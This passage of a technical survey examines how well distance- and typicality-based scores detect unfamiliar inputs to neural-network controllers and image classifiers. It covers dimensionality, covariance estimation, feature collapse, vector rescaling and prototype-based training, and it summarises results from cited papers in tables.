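A lower fuzzifier makes this worse. With the value of 1.5 that Dale and Keller recommend, a threshold of 0.05 already flags 82% of ordinary inputs in eight dimensions.

The ranking of inputs has not changed, so the AUROC is unaffected and a new threshold solves the problem. That threshold can come from the chi-squared distribution, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' Atari agents. But real representations are seldom exactly Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold using the scores of healthy inputs that were not used to fit the clusters.

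However, rounding can destroy the ranking. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, exp(−d²/2) rounds to zero once d² exceeds about 207. In 512 dimensions, almost all inputs would tie at zero, whether ordinary or not. Using the negative log typicality, here d²/2, avoids this.

The estimated scale of each cluster also has to be more accurate in high dimensions. Suppose a threshold is set to allow 5% false alarms, but the cluster's true standard deviation is 10% larger in every direction than the estimate. The false-alarm rate becomes 12% in 8 dimensions and 92% in 512. Ordinary inputs in 512 dimensions lie in a thin shell around the centre, and the underestimate leaves most of that shell beyond the threshold.

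Errors of this kind are likely if all clusters share one scale. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) measured the radius around each cluster's centre that contains 95% of its training images. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest in the representation they examined, so they propose a separate threshold for each cluster. Typicality can do much the same by giving each cluster its own η.

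### A small fault among many healthy dimensions

A new threshold cannot help when the ranking itself gets worse. Suppose a fault shifts an input by five standard deviations in one direction and leaves the other directions alone. The AUROC of the squared Mahalanobis distance follows in four steps:

1. For an ordinary input, d² has a mean of D and a variance of 2D.
2. In the faulty direction, the squared deviation changes from z² to (5 + z)² = 25 + 10z + z², where z is an ordinary random deviation. This adds 25 to the mean of d² and 100 to its variance.
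3. The difference between a faulty and an ordinary score therefore has a mean of 25 and a variance of 4D + 100.
4. If this difference is roughly normal, the probability that it is positive is

AUROC ≈ Φ(25 / √(4D + 100))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Dimensions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 |
| 32 | 0.951 |
| 128 | 0.844 |
| 512 | 0.705 |
| 2,048 | 0.608 |

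The FPR95 rises from about 3% in 8 dimensions to about 82% in 512. The fault stays the same size, and a detector that used only the affected direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. But every healthy dimension adds random variation to the total. To keep an AUROC of 0.95, the shift would have to grow from 4.0 standard deviations in 8 dimensions to 8.9 in 512.

However, more dimensions make a fault easier to detect if it affects all of them, as on Mittag and colleagues' robots. If all readings become 20% noisier, the AUROC rises from 0.69 in 8 dimensions to above 0.999 in 512.

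One remedy is to make the representation depend on fewer features. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, observe that a tail matters for recognising a dog but perhaps not for recognising a bird. So during training, their network scores each class using only the features that contribute most to it for the given image. The detector then computes nearest-neighbour distance in the resulting representation.

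With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, this raised the average AUROC from 0.853 to 0.908. The Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network scored 0.803. The share of OOD images that passed as normal fell from 47% to 31%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. With CIFAR-10, AUROC rose less, from 0.879 to 0.898 for near OOD images and from 0.964 to 0.972 for far ones.

These results don't isolate the effect of dimensionality. Ghosal and colleagues select features during training, but their test-time distance still uses the whole feature vector, so the improvement may come from a better representation. A monitor added to an already trained controller would not have that representation.

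Another remedy subtracts a background distance. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, analyse a score of the form

S = minₖ dₖ² − d₀²

where dₖ is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of class k, and d₀ is the distance to the mean of all the data, using the covariance of all the data. In a direction where the classes do not differ, an input deviates about equally from both centres, so its contribution nearly cancels. Only the directions that distinguish the classes still count.

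On CIFAR-100, this subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.80 for near OOD images and from 0.69 to 0.83 for far ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it added only 0.01 for near images and almost nothing for far ones. The new score no longer ranks inputs as typicality does. It also cancels the effect of a fault in any of the ignored directions, which is a serious drawback if a broken sensor affects one of them.

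### Distances that become nearly equal

In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the classical theorem on distance concentration. Let d be the distance from a random query to a random data point. If there is a constant p > 0 for which

Var(dᵖ) / E(dᵖ)² → 0

as the number of dimensions grows, then the nearest and farthest points end up at almost the same distance. More exactly, for a fixed number of data points and any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest distance is at most 1 + ε times the nearest one approaches 1.

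The ratio in this condition is the relative variance, which measures the spread of distances relative to their size. For p = 2 and distances from the centre of a Gaussian cluster with independent readings, it is 2D/D² = 2/D, which is 0.25 in 8 dimensions and 0.004 in 512.

The effect appears well before 512 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest, but in twenty dimensions it was only four times as far.

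Angelov's data density shows what this does to a typicality score. Angelov and colleagues define density as the inverse of a standardised eccentricity, which is twice a point's sum of squared distances to all k points, divided by the average of such sums. With the Mahalanobis distance, the point's sum is k(d² + D) and the average sum is 2kD. The density is therefore

1 / (1 + d²/D)

Since d²/D approaches 1 for ordinary points in independent Gaussian data, their density approaches 1/2:

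| Dimensions | Range containing 90% of ordinary densities | Density at the average squared distance after a five-standard-deviation shift in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 to 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.41 to 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 512 | 0.475 to 0.527 | 0.49 |

A fixed threshold now fails by missing unfamiliar inputs. The three-standard-deviation rule corresponds to a density of 0.1, or d² = 9D. A shift in one direction must reach 8 standard deviations in 8 dimensions, or 64 in 512 dimensions, to raise the average d² to that level.

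Neighbourhoods also stop being local. Ghosal and colleagues consider 50,000 points spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1. In 2,048 dimensions, a smaller cube needs sides of 0.996 to contain ten of the points, so it covers almost the full range of every feature. In 8 dimensions, sides of 0.34 would be enough. They also prove a lower bound on the gap between the estimated densities of normal and OOD inputs. It contains an error term that grows with the number of dimensions m,

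(k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)

where N is the number of training points and k the number of neighbours. Because this is a lower bound, it shows that the guarantee weakens, not that detection must fail. Using very few dimensions is no solution either, since they may not contain the information that separates the two groups.

### When data escape concentration

The theorem applies only if the relative variance goes to zero, and correlated data can prevent this. Beyer and colleagues generated up to 100 readings from two random numbers, and distances behaved as they would in one or two dimensions. But correlation does not always have this effect. When each reading was half the previous one plus new randomness, distances concentrated almost as fast as with independent readings.

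Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, explain the difference by proving the converse. If the relative variance does not vanish, neither does the relative gap between the nearest and farthest distances, provided that the sample is large enough. They apply this to data in which a few hidden factors influence many readings. With one factor y, reading i is

xᵢ = aᵢy + δᵢ

where aᵢ is a constant and δᵢ is independent noise. As readings are added, the relative variance of the squared distance from the origin approaches

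Var(y²) / (E(y²) + N/A)²

where N/A is the total noise variance divided by the sum of the aᵢ². In one of their simulations, y is uniform between 0 and 2 and the aᵢ approach 1. The limit is then 0.80 without noise and 0.26 with a noise variance of 1, so distances stay spread out even with unlimited readings. If the readings that the factor influences become a vanishing share of the total, N/A grows without limit and the distances concentrate after all.

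A robot's readings may be better described as related than as independent, because one movement affects many joints and pixels. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) cites an earlier claim that concentration depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. Durrant and Kabán show that this is not always true, because distances can stay spread out even with an unlimited number of hidden factors, if those factors overlap in the readings they influence.

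The Mahalanobis distance removes this protection because it rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. For Gaussian data, the relative variance then returns to 2/D, however strongly the original readings vary together. A direction that contains only faint noise counts as much as one that describes the robot's main movement.

Well-separated clusters also avoid this problem, because a point inside one cluster is much closer to its own cluster than to the others, but the separation has to grow with the number of dimensions. If two Gaussian clusters have unit variance and centres 10 apart, a typical point in 8 dimensions is 2.8 from its own centre and 10.4 from the other. In 512 dimensions, these distances are 22.6 and 24.7.

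Beyer and colleagues add that the query must fall inside one of the clusters, or the choice of nearest cluster can become as meaningless as the choice of nearest point. Unfamiliar inputs break this condition. A typicality score can still detect them, because their distance to the nearest prototype only has to be larger than usual, but that prototype may be a poor guide to what the input resembles.

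### How many directions a representation really uses

Effective rank estimates how many directions of a representation carry substantial variance. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as the smallest k for which the k strongest directions explain at least a share 1 − δ of the total variance. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the directions in descending order, the condition is

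(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_D) ≥ 1 − δ

*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) applies a measure of this kind to the last hidden layer of reinforcement learning policies, with δ = 0.01.

The effective rank of a trained controller's features can be very low. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) trained networks of 2, 8 and 16 layers on three small tasks. By the end of training, the effective rank of the last hidden layer had dropped to a minimal value on all three tasks, whatever the network's depth. When it reached 1, every unit in the layer was stuck at zero and agents performed poorly. Rank also fell steadily from the lower layers to the higher ones, so a monitor may have more directions to use in an earlier layer.

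A low effective rank reduces concentration, but it does not make a representation good for detection. *RankMe* (2022) found that image encoders trained without labels tend to be more useful on other data sets when their representations of the training images have a higher measured rank.

Effective rank also helps to show what is at stake in the choice of distance. Take a representation with 512 independent features, of which 10 have a variance of 100 and 502 have a variance of 0.01. The first 10 contain 99.5% of the variance, so the effective rank is 10. Here are the AUROCs for two possible faults, using the same approximation as before:

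| Fault | Euclidean distance, all features | Mahalanobis distance, all features | Mahalanobis distance, 10 strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations in a strong feature | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 20 standard deviations in a weak feature | 0.50 | practically 1 | 0.50 |

Projecting onto the directions where normal inputs vary most, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), removes the dilution but also discards any evidence in the other directions. It is the right remedy only if unfamiliar inputs differ from normal ones in the directions that are kept. The discarded directions contain evidence only if training has preserved it.

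### Too few samples for the covariance

These calculations all assume that the cluster's mean and covariance are known. A covariance matrix has D(D + 1)/2 separate entries to estimate, which is 36 for the lander's eight readings and 131,328 for 512 features. If a cluster has no more training points than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

Slightly more data are not enough. For a Gaussian cluster with n training points, the squared distance of a new ordinary input averages

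D(n² − 1) / (n(n − D − 2))

whereas the training points themselves average just under D. In 512 dimensions, the results are:

| Training points | Average squared distance, training points | Average squared distance, new ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 511 | 3,572 |
| 1,024 | 511 | 1,028 |
| 5,120 | 512 | 569 |
| 51,200 | 512 | 517 |

With 1,024 points, a threshold taken from the training data would flag nearly every healthy input. At fifty steps per second, 1,024 points cover only about twenty seconds of flight, and consecutive states are so similar that they provide less information than independent samples. Taking the threshold from separate healthy flights corrects the false alarms but not the ranking, because the estimate still exaggerates the differences in variance between directions. The distance therefore gives far too much weight to some directions that only appear to have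 little variance.

The usual remedy is to share one covariance among all clusters. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the standard image detector subtracts each class's mean from the feature vectors of that class's images, then computes a single covariance from all the deviations. *MahaVar* credits Müller and Hein with improving this method by first rescaling each feature vector to length 1, so that the classes fit the Gaussian assumption better.

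Sharing is a compromise, because clusters do differ in shape. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of 1,000 ImageNet classes and found larger differences than chance would produce if the true covariances were equal. They therefore use a hierarchical prior, which pulls each class's covariance toward the shared one. Leaving aside uncertainty about the mean, the estimate for class k is

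Σₖ = (aΣ₀ + nₖSₖ) / (a + nₖ)

where Σ₀ is the shared covariance, Sₖ is the covariance of the class's own nₖ samples, and a controls the strength of the pull. The shared covariance counts as much as a extra samples. The method learns the strength from the training data, so nobody needs examples of OOD inputs to set it.

They tested this with scores that compare each class with a background distribution, much like the subtraction described earlier. The scores therefore do not rank inputs exactly as typicality does, but the comparison between covariances is still informative. A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance of each feature and ignores correlations. These are the AUROCs:

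| Covariance | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.927 |
| Separate, full | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| Separate, diagonal | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.909 |

Fitting a separate full covariance for each class worked best on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class for 512 features. It was no longer best on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class. On ImageNet, with 768 features and 1,000 classes, it requires about 295 million covariance entries, and it did much worse than the alternatives despite the prior.

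Linderman and colleagues then used PCA to reduce the ImageNet features to different numbers of dimensions. Detection with full covariances stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, and detection with diagonal covariances was considerably better, especially on near OOD images. The fitted models' accuracy at classifying ordinary images kept improving up to about 256 dimensions. The dimensions beyond 128 therefore evidently contained useful information, but it did not improve OOD detection with full covariances.

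A shared or diagonal covariance is therefore a sensible starting point for a controller with few recorded flights. However, a diagonal covariance ignores correlations between variables, so it cannot detect that a lander is tipping over if its tilt and angular velocity are each normal on their own.

### Finding clusters in many dimensions

A cluster's position can be as hard to estimate as its shape. In typicality-based clustering, every training point influences the position of every cluster centre, which works badly when distances are nearly equal.

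In the earlier example, the two cluster centres are 10 apart. With equal numbers of points, a fuzzifier of 2 and η = D, points from the other cluster have a typicality of about 0.07 in 8 dimensions, compared with 0.50 for the centre's own points. One update moves the centre about 2% of the way toward the other cluster. In 512 dimensions, the other cluster's points have a typicality of 0.46, still compared with 0.50 for the centre's own, and one update moves the centre about 45% of the way. Both centres quickly move close to the overall mean, although a flat boundary halfway between the clusters would separate them almost perfectly. This did not happen with Dale and Keller's groups in 1,024 dimensions because they were much farther apart.

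K-means assigns each point to only one cluster, so it avoids this problem, but it may have others. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other clustering methods in an image detector. The detector divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster, which form the limits of a box. The basic anomaly score is the number of features that lie outside the best-fitting box for the class that the network predicts.

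Having many dimensions also affects this score, although it does not rank inputs as typicality does. A new ordinary value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1). For a cluster of 71 images with 512 features each, about 14 features of a new ordinary image will therefore fall outside the box. Earlier box detectors rejected an input if any feature was outside. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead count the features outside the box, which lets them choose a suitable threshold.

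Researchers compared k-means with three versions of hierarchical clustering, which starts with small groups and repeatedly merges the two closest. Complete linkage, the version that defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members, gave the best results for far OOD images. The choice of method mattered less for near OOD images.

Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the weakness of k-means to Euclidean distances becoming less informative in high dimensions, but they did not test this explanation separately. Another plausible explanation is that complete linkage suits boxes better. A single extreme image can stretch a box, and complete linkage avoids groups with distant members, whereas k-means minimises the average squared distance to the centre. A typicality score uses centres and average distances, so a different clustering method could work best for it.

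More clusters helped on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced the AUROC for near OOD images on CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many images. The default number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, so a CIFAR-100 cluster contains only about 23 images, and its limits depend heavily on which images happen to be in it.

The detector's results also show that extra dimensions can help or harm depending on the OOD inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues began with the last hidden layer and added features from progressively earlier layers:

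| Features used | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| With two convolutional layers per block | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| With four convolutional layers per block | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.762 |

Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures. Far OOD images often differ from the training data in these, so adding features from early layers can help detect them. Near OOD images have similar textures to the training data, and on CIFAR-100 the added features mostly diluted the evidence from the last layer.

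To make clustering easier, Yahiaoui and colleagues form the clusters with a smaller set of features than they use for the boxes. For each channel of a convolutional layer, this set contains only the share of image positions where the channel is active. A typicality monitor could similarly assign training states to clusters in a compact representation, then estimate each cluster's centre and scale in a richer one. The gain might be modest, since changing the clustering features altered the AUROCs in Yahiaoui and colleagues' experiments by less than 0.02.

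## What does training do to a representation that hides unfamiliar inputs?

A score with perfectly estimated clusters can still miss an unfamiliar input, because the network may remove what distinguishes that input from familiar ones before it computes the representation. If two very different images produce the same vector, every score computed from that vector, including typicality, is the same for both, so more data or fewer dimensions would not help.

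### A steering network that ignores colour

Suppose a small network steers a car using the car's offset x from the middle of the lane and the road's colour c, both taken from a camera. It computes one internal value, z = ax + bc, and steers in proportion to z. The training roads were various shades of grey, and the shade never affected the correct steering, so any b other than zero only adds error. Training also usually penalises large weights, which pushes b toward zero. With b at zero, the representation is ax, and a red road gives the same z as a grey one. If the car has the same offsets on both roads, a typicality score computed from z has an AUROC of 0.5 at telling the roads apart.

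Ignoring colour may be harmless. Red paint does not change how the car should steer, so a warning would be a nuisance. But a white road may be covered in snow, and the network does not detect that either, because colour never mattered in its training data.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a linear classifier with two classes. Each input is x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the class. With a penalty on the weights, the best representation z = Ax keeps only the direction a. A shift δ perpendicular to a then gives Aδ = 0, however large δ is.

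### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two classes, each a round group of points in a plane. An ordinary network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives feature collapse as a reason distance and density scores can both fail.

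*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks with the same accuracy on a toy problem and concludes that test accuracy alone cannot reveal collapse. A controller's average return presumably can't either, since both are measured on familiar inputs.

The usual remedy limits how much the network f can distort distances:

K_L · d(x, y) ≤ d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K_U · d(x, y)

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps similar inputs together. A residual layer, which adds a computed value g(x) to its input x, satisfies both limits if g always changes less than x does. For example, if g changes by at most 0.9 times as much as x, two inputs 10 apart produce outputs at least 1 apart.

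van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this constraint on two existing methods. Both place a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of a network's representation. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876 without the constraint, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. Classification accuracy rose only from about 94% to 96%. The constrained versions also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit.

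In practice the protection is incomplete. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most methods work better when g's output can change more than its input does, which removes the guarantee. The steps that shrink an image inside a convolutional network also cause some collapse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, and that residual connections provided most of the benefit of the distance constraint.

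Preserving every difference can also cause problems. In the same paper, forcing a network trained on plain handwritten digits to encode colour made it perform worse on coloured digits. For a camera-based controller, a representation that preserved pixel distances would make harmless camera movements look unfamiliar.

### When tight clusters help and when they harm

Neural collapse is a related effect of training a classifier for a long time. The representations of each class move closer to their mean, and the class means become equally distant from each other.

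Training that tightens clusters can make typicality more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs if those inputs stay where they are, but less sensitive if they also move toward the clusters. Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 and an unfamiliar input lies 3 from its centre. With η equal to the cluster's variance and a fuzzifier of 2, the input's typicality is 0.10. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 and leaves the input where it is, typicality falls to 0.004. If training also moves the input to within 0.1 of the centre, typicality rises to 0.80.

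Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that stronger collapse improved detection. They trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them on eight other image sets. One part of each network, the encoder, had a training penalty that discouraged collapse. A later part, the projector, had fixed weights that encouraged it. These are the results for one of the networks, VGG17:

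| Part of the network | OOD images missed | Error rate when learning new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder (weak collapse) | 88% | 42% |
| Projector (strong collapse) | 65% | 66% |

The middle column gives the share of OOD images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. Papers on image classifiers often call this figure FPR95 too, although it measures missed OOD images, not false alarms.

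The last column shows the drawback of collapse, which is that the projector had discarded differences a classifier would need to learn new classes. Harun and colleagues used an energy score, which depends on the classifier's outputs, so their results are only indirect evidence about distance and typicality. Collapse also does not explain every improvement. A small transformer missed 90% of OOD images with ordinary training and 83% with their method, although its clusters were slightly looser by their main measure.

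### Training data that all look alike

Yang and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about collapse, using data sets whose images all have the same general appearance, such as satellite images or microscope slides of tissue. Features that distinguish a satellite image from a photograph of food do not help to tell a forest from a river, so keeping them does not reduce the training loss. The differences between C class means span at most C − 1 directions, and a fully collapsed network keeps only those directions.

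The measurements mostly agree with this account. In six of the eight data sets, the effective rank of a network with 2,048 features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of waste, which vary widely within each class.

Many robots learn from one camera in one building, so these data sets may resemble robot data more closely than CIFAR-10 does. Yang and colleagues tested near OOD images, which show new classes with the same general appearance, and far OOD images, which come from entirely different sources. The FPR95s below are for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight data sets. Here, FPR95 does count false alarms.

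| Network and training | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 70% | 26% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 81% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 59% | 14% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 81% | 1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 68% | 22% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with guidance | 64% | 21% |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose image encoder trained on varied images without labels. Before fine-tuning, it detected far OOD images almost perfectly but detected new classes poorly. Fine-tuning it on one type of image raised its FPR95 on far OOD images from 1% to 22%. A monitor for a fine-tuned robot model could therefore benefit from keeping a copy of the original encoder.

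The guided networks learned from DINOv2 in three steps:

1. Compute DINOv2's representation of each training image, and remove the directions that separate the class means.
2. Train the new network to classify images and, through an extra output layer, to predict the direction of what remains.
3. Discard DINOv2 and the extra layer after training.

This reduced the far FPR95 for nearest-neighbour distance from 35% to 23%, but the near FPR95 only from 70% to 68%. Even the best method in the table would flag more than half of normal images to catch 95% of the new classes.

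### Information that the task does not use

A network rarely removes task-irrelevant information completely. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show that what remains can be enough to detect OOD images. They split a CIFAR-10 classifier's 512 directions into the nine with the largest variance and the other 503, then used each group to classify ordinary images and to detect images of house numbers.

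| Directions | Classification accuracy | AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| Strongest 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

(For the AUROCs, they subtracted the nearest class mean before finding the directions, so the groups in the two columns are not exactly the same.)

The weak directions were nearly useless for classification but detected OOD images as well as the full representation did. Mahalanobis distance can use them because it rescales every direction to the same variance, which amplifies deviations in the weak ones. Euclidean distance does not rescale them, and its AUROC was 0.893.

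Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted a single Gaussian to all of the images, ignoring their classes. Its AUROC was again 0.939. Typicality with one cluster and the same covariance would give the same result, which is encouraging for controllers without class labels. But when they combined several layers of another CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on OOD sets they had not used for tuning, the single Gaussian's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than with one Gaussian per class. With CIFAR-100, it was 0.02 to 0.03 higher.

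These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because a signal can be weak without being absent. In 38 of 40 tests on networks with ordinary training, they found that OOD images had larger components outside the main class directions than normal images did. The Mahalanobis distance can amplify such a component, but no method can recover one that is exactly zero.

Amplification is also limited in practice by the small constant that programs often add to every variance so that the covariance matrix has a stable inverse. Suppose normal data have a variance of 0.0001 in one direction, and an unfamiliar input deviates by 0.1, or ten standard deviations. The deviation adds 100 to the squared distance. With a constant of 0.01, it adds only about 1, no more than an ordinary input would add without the constant.

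### The length of a feature vector

A distance score can also fail because it depends on the wrong property of the representation. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the Mahalanobis distance worked well on some image classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. They traced much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied far more than they would for Gaussian data. On one network where the score worked badly, longer vectors tended to get higher anomaly scores, whether or not the image was familiar.

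Suppose a cluster's centre is (4, 0). A normal input at (8, 0) points in the same direction but is twice as long, and its distance from the centre is 4. An unfamiliar input at (1, 1) points in a different direction, but its distance is only 3.2, so it looks more familiar. If we rescale every vector to length 1, the normal input coincides with the centre and the unfamiliar one is 0.77 away.

Images with little variation, such as a plain black image, often produce short vectors, so the unscaled Mahalanobis distance can miss them. This could matter for a robot whose camera goes dark. Müller and Hein tested three networks on 17 types of simple artificial image, counting a type as a failure if the distance missed at least 10% of its images. The unscaled distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 types in the three networks, and on none after rescaling.

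Rescaling also moves the clusters used by the typicality score, so their centres and scales have to be computed from the rescaled training vectors. Rescaling should be used only on learned representations, not raw readings. If all eight of a lander's raw readings doubled, their vector would keep the same direction, and rescaling would hide the change completely.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) deal with extreme activations differently in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*. They clip each activation to a range around its training mean, which they call the feature's typical set, before computing an energy score. This meaning of "typical" is unrelated to clusters. Clipping reduced the error rate on ImageNet by up to 5 percentage points compared with earlier methods, but it could harm a distance score. If the directions are independent, an activation ten standard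 deviations from its mean adds 100 to the squared distance, but only 4 after clipping at two standard deviations.

### How distance scores stand on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a shared set of tests for methods that detect unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended it to ImageNet and large pre-trained models. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers more than 35 methods and their combinations.

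Müller and Hein compared distance scores with other methods on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five of OpenOOD's image sets. The table gives the share of OOD images missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. For three of the networks, the near column averages the results on two image sets and the far column averages the results on three. The relative distance subtracts the distance to the mean of all the data, as does the score Linderman and colleagues analysed.

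| Score | Near OOD, 3 networks | Far OOD, 3 networks | All five sets, 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 58% | 37% | 53% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 61% | 21% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58% | 20% | 42% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 54% | 20% | 42% |
| Mahalanobis distance, rescaled vectors | 44% | 15% | 35% |
| Relative distance, rescaled vectors | 46% | 18% | 39% |

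With rescaled vectors, the Mahalanobis distance was the best method for 30 of the 44 networks, and the relative distance was best for another 6. Rescaling improved the Mahalanobis distance on all but three networks, two of which already had feature vectors of fairly consistent length. On CIFAR-100, rescaling reduced the share of missed images from 53% to 44%, averaged over eight networks.

The relative distance helped with near OOD images only when the vectors kept their original lengths. This suggests that subtracting the background distance and rescaling the vectors partly correct the same problem.

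The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. With rescaled vectors, the Mahalanobis distance missed 18% of OOD images on the best network and 52% on the worst. Müller and Hein warn that most of these OOD sets contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, a set cleaned of such images, rescaling helped even more, by 11 percentage points on average.

### Contrastive training

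If ordinary training produces poor clusters, another option is to train for better ones. Keshtmand and colleagues used contrastive training, which can group images by class. The self-supervised version uses no labels, so it groups altered copies of the same image instead.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that the supervised version formed well-separated clusters on CIFAR-10. In a typical k-means cluster of its representation, about 90% of the images came from one class. Self-supervised training gave closely overlapping clusters, and treating all the data as a single cluster worked better. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier with a score based on the angle between vectors beat every contrastive method. They conclude that no method is best for all networks and data sets.

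Contrastive training did even worse on Yang and colleagues' uniform data sets, where it raised the Mahalanobis distance's far FPR95 from 26% to 32%. Pulling the examples of a class together does not preserve features that all the classes share.

Differences in vector length can also make a typicality score miss unfamiliar inputs. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 95% of OOD images on a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training. Rescaling the vectors reduced this to 44%, probably because contrastive training compares only the directions of vectors, which leaves their lengths free to vary.

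### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype summarizes a varied class poorly. PALM, an earlier training method, gives every class the same number of prototypes, for example six. Two methods from 2026 let the number vary.

In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) adjust the number of prototypes during training. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when the images assigned to it have more than twice the average variance for that class. It later removes prototypes that are too close to another class relative to their distance from the nearest prototype of their own class. On CIFAR-100, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class.

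Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose the number of prototypes for each class before training. Their method, APEX, fits Gaussian mixtures to DINOv2's representations of each class and uses a statistical criterion to balance a closer fit against extra clusters. They found that 55 of PALM's 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, such as leopard with tiger or bus with train, while none of APEX's did.

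These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, averaged over five far and four near OOD sets. CIDER uses one prototype per class.

| Training and score | Far OOD | Near OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, highest class probability | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis distance | 0.859 | 0.778 |
| Contrastive, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.861 | 0.790 |
| CIDER | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| PALM | 0.925 | 0.798 |
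| PID | 0.939 | 0.800 |
| APEX | 0.929 | 0.810 |

On far OOD images, PID and APEX improved on the contrastive Mahalanobis distance by 0.08 and 0.07. On near OOD images, they gained only 0.02 and 0.03, mostly from one set of resized ImageNet photographs. Without that set, the near averages are 0.747 for PID and 0.768 for APEX, compared with 0.767 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.771 for nearest-neighbour distance. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, PID had an AUROC of 0.677, below the 0.763 of an ordinary classifier's highest class probability.

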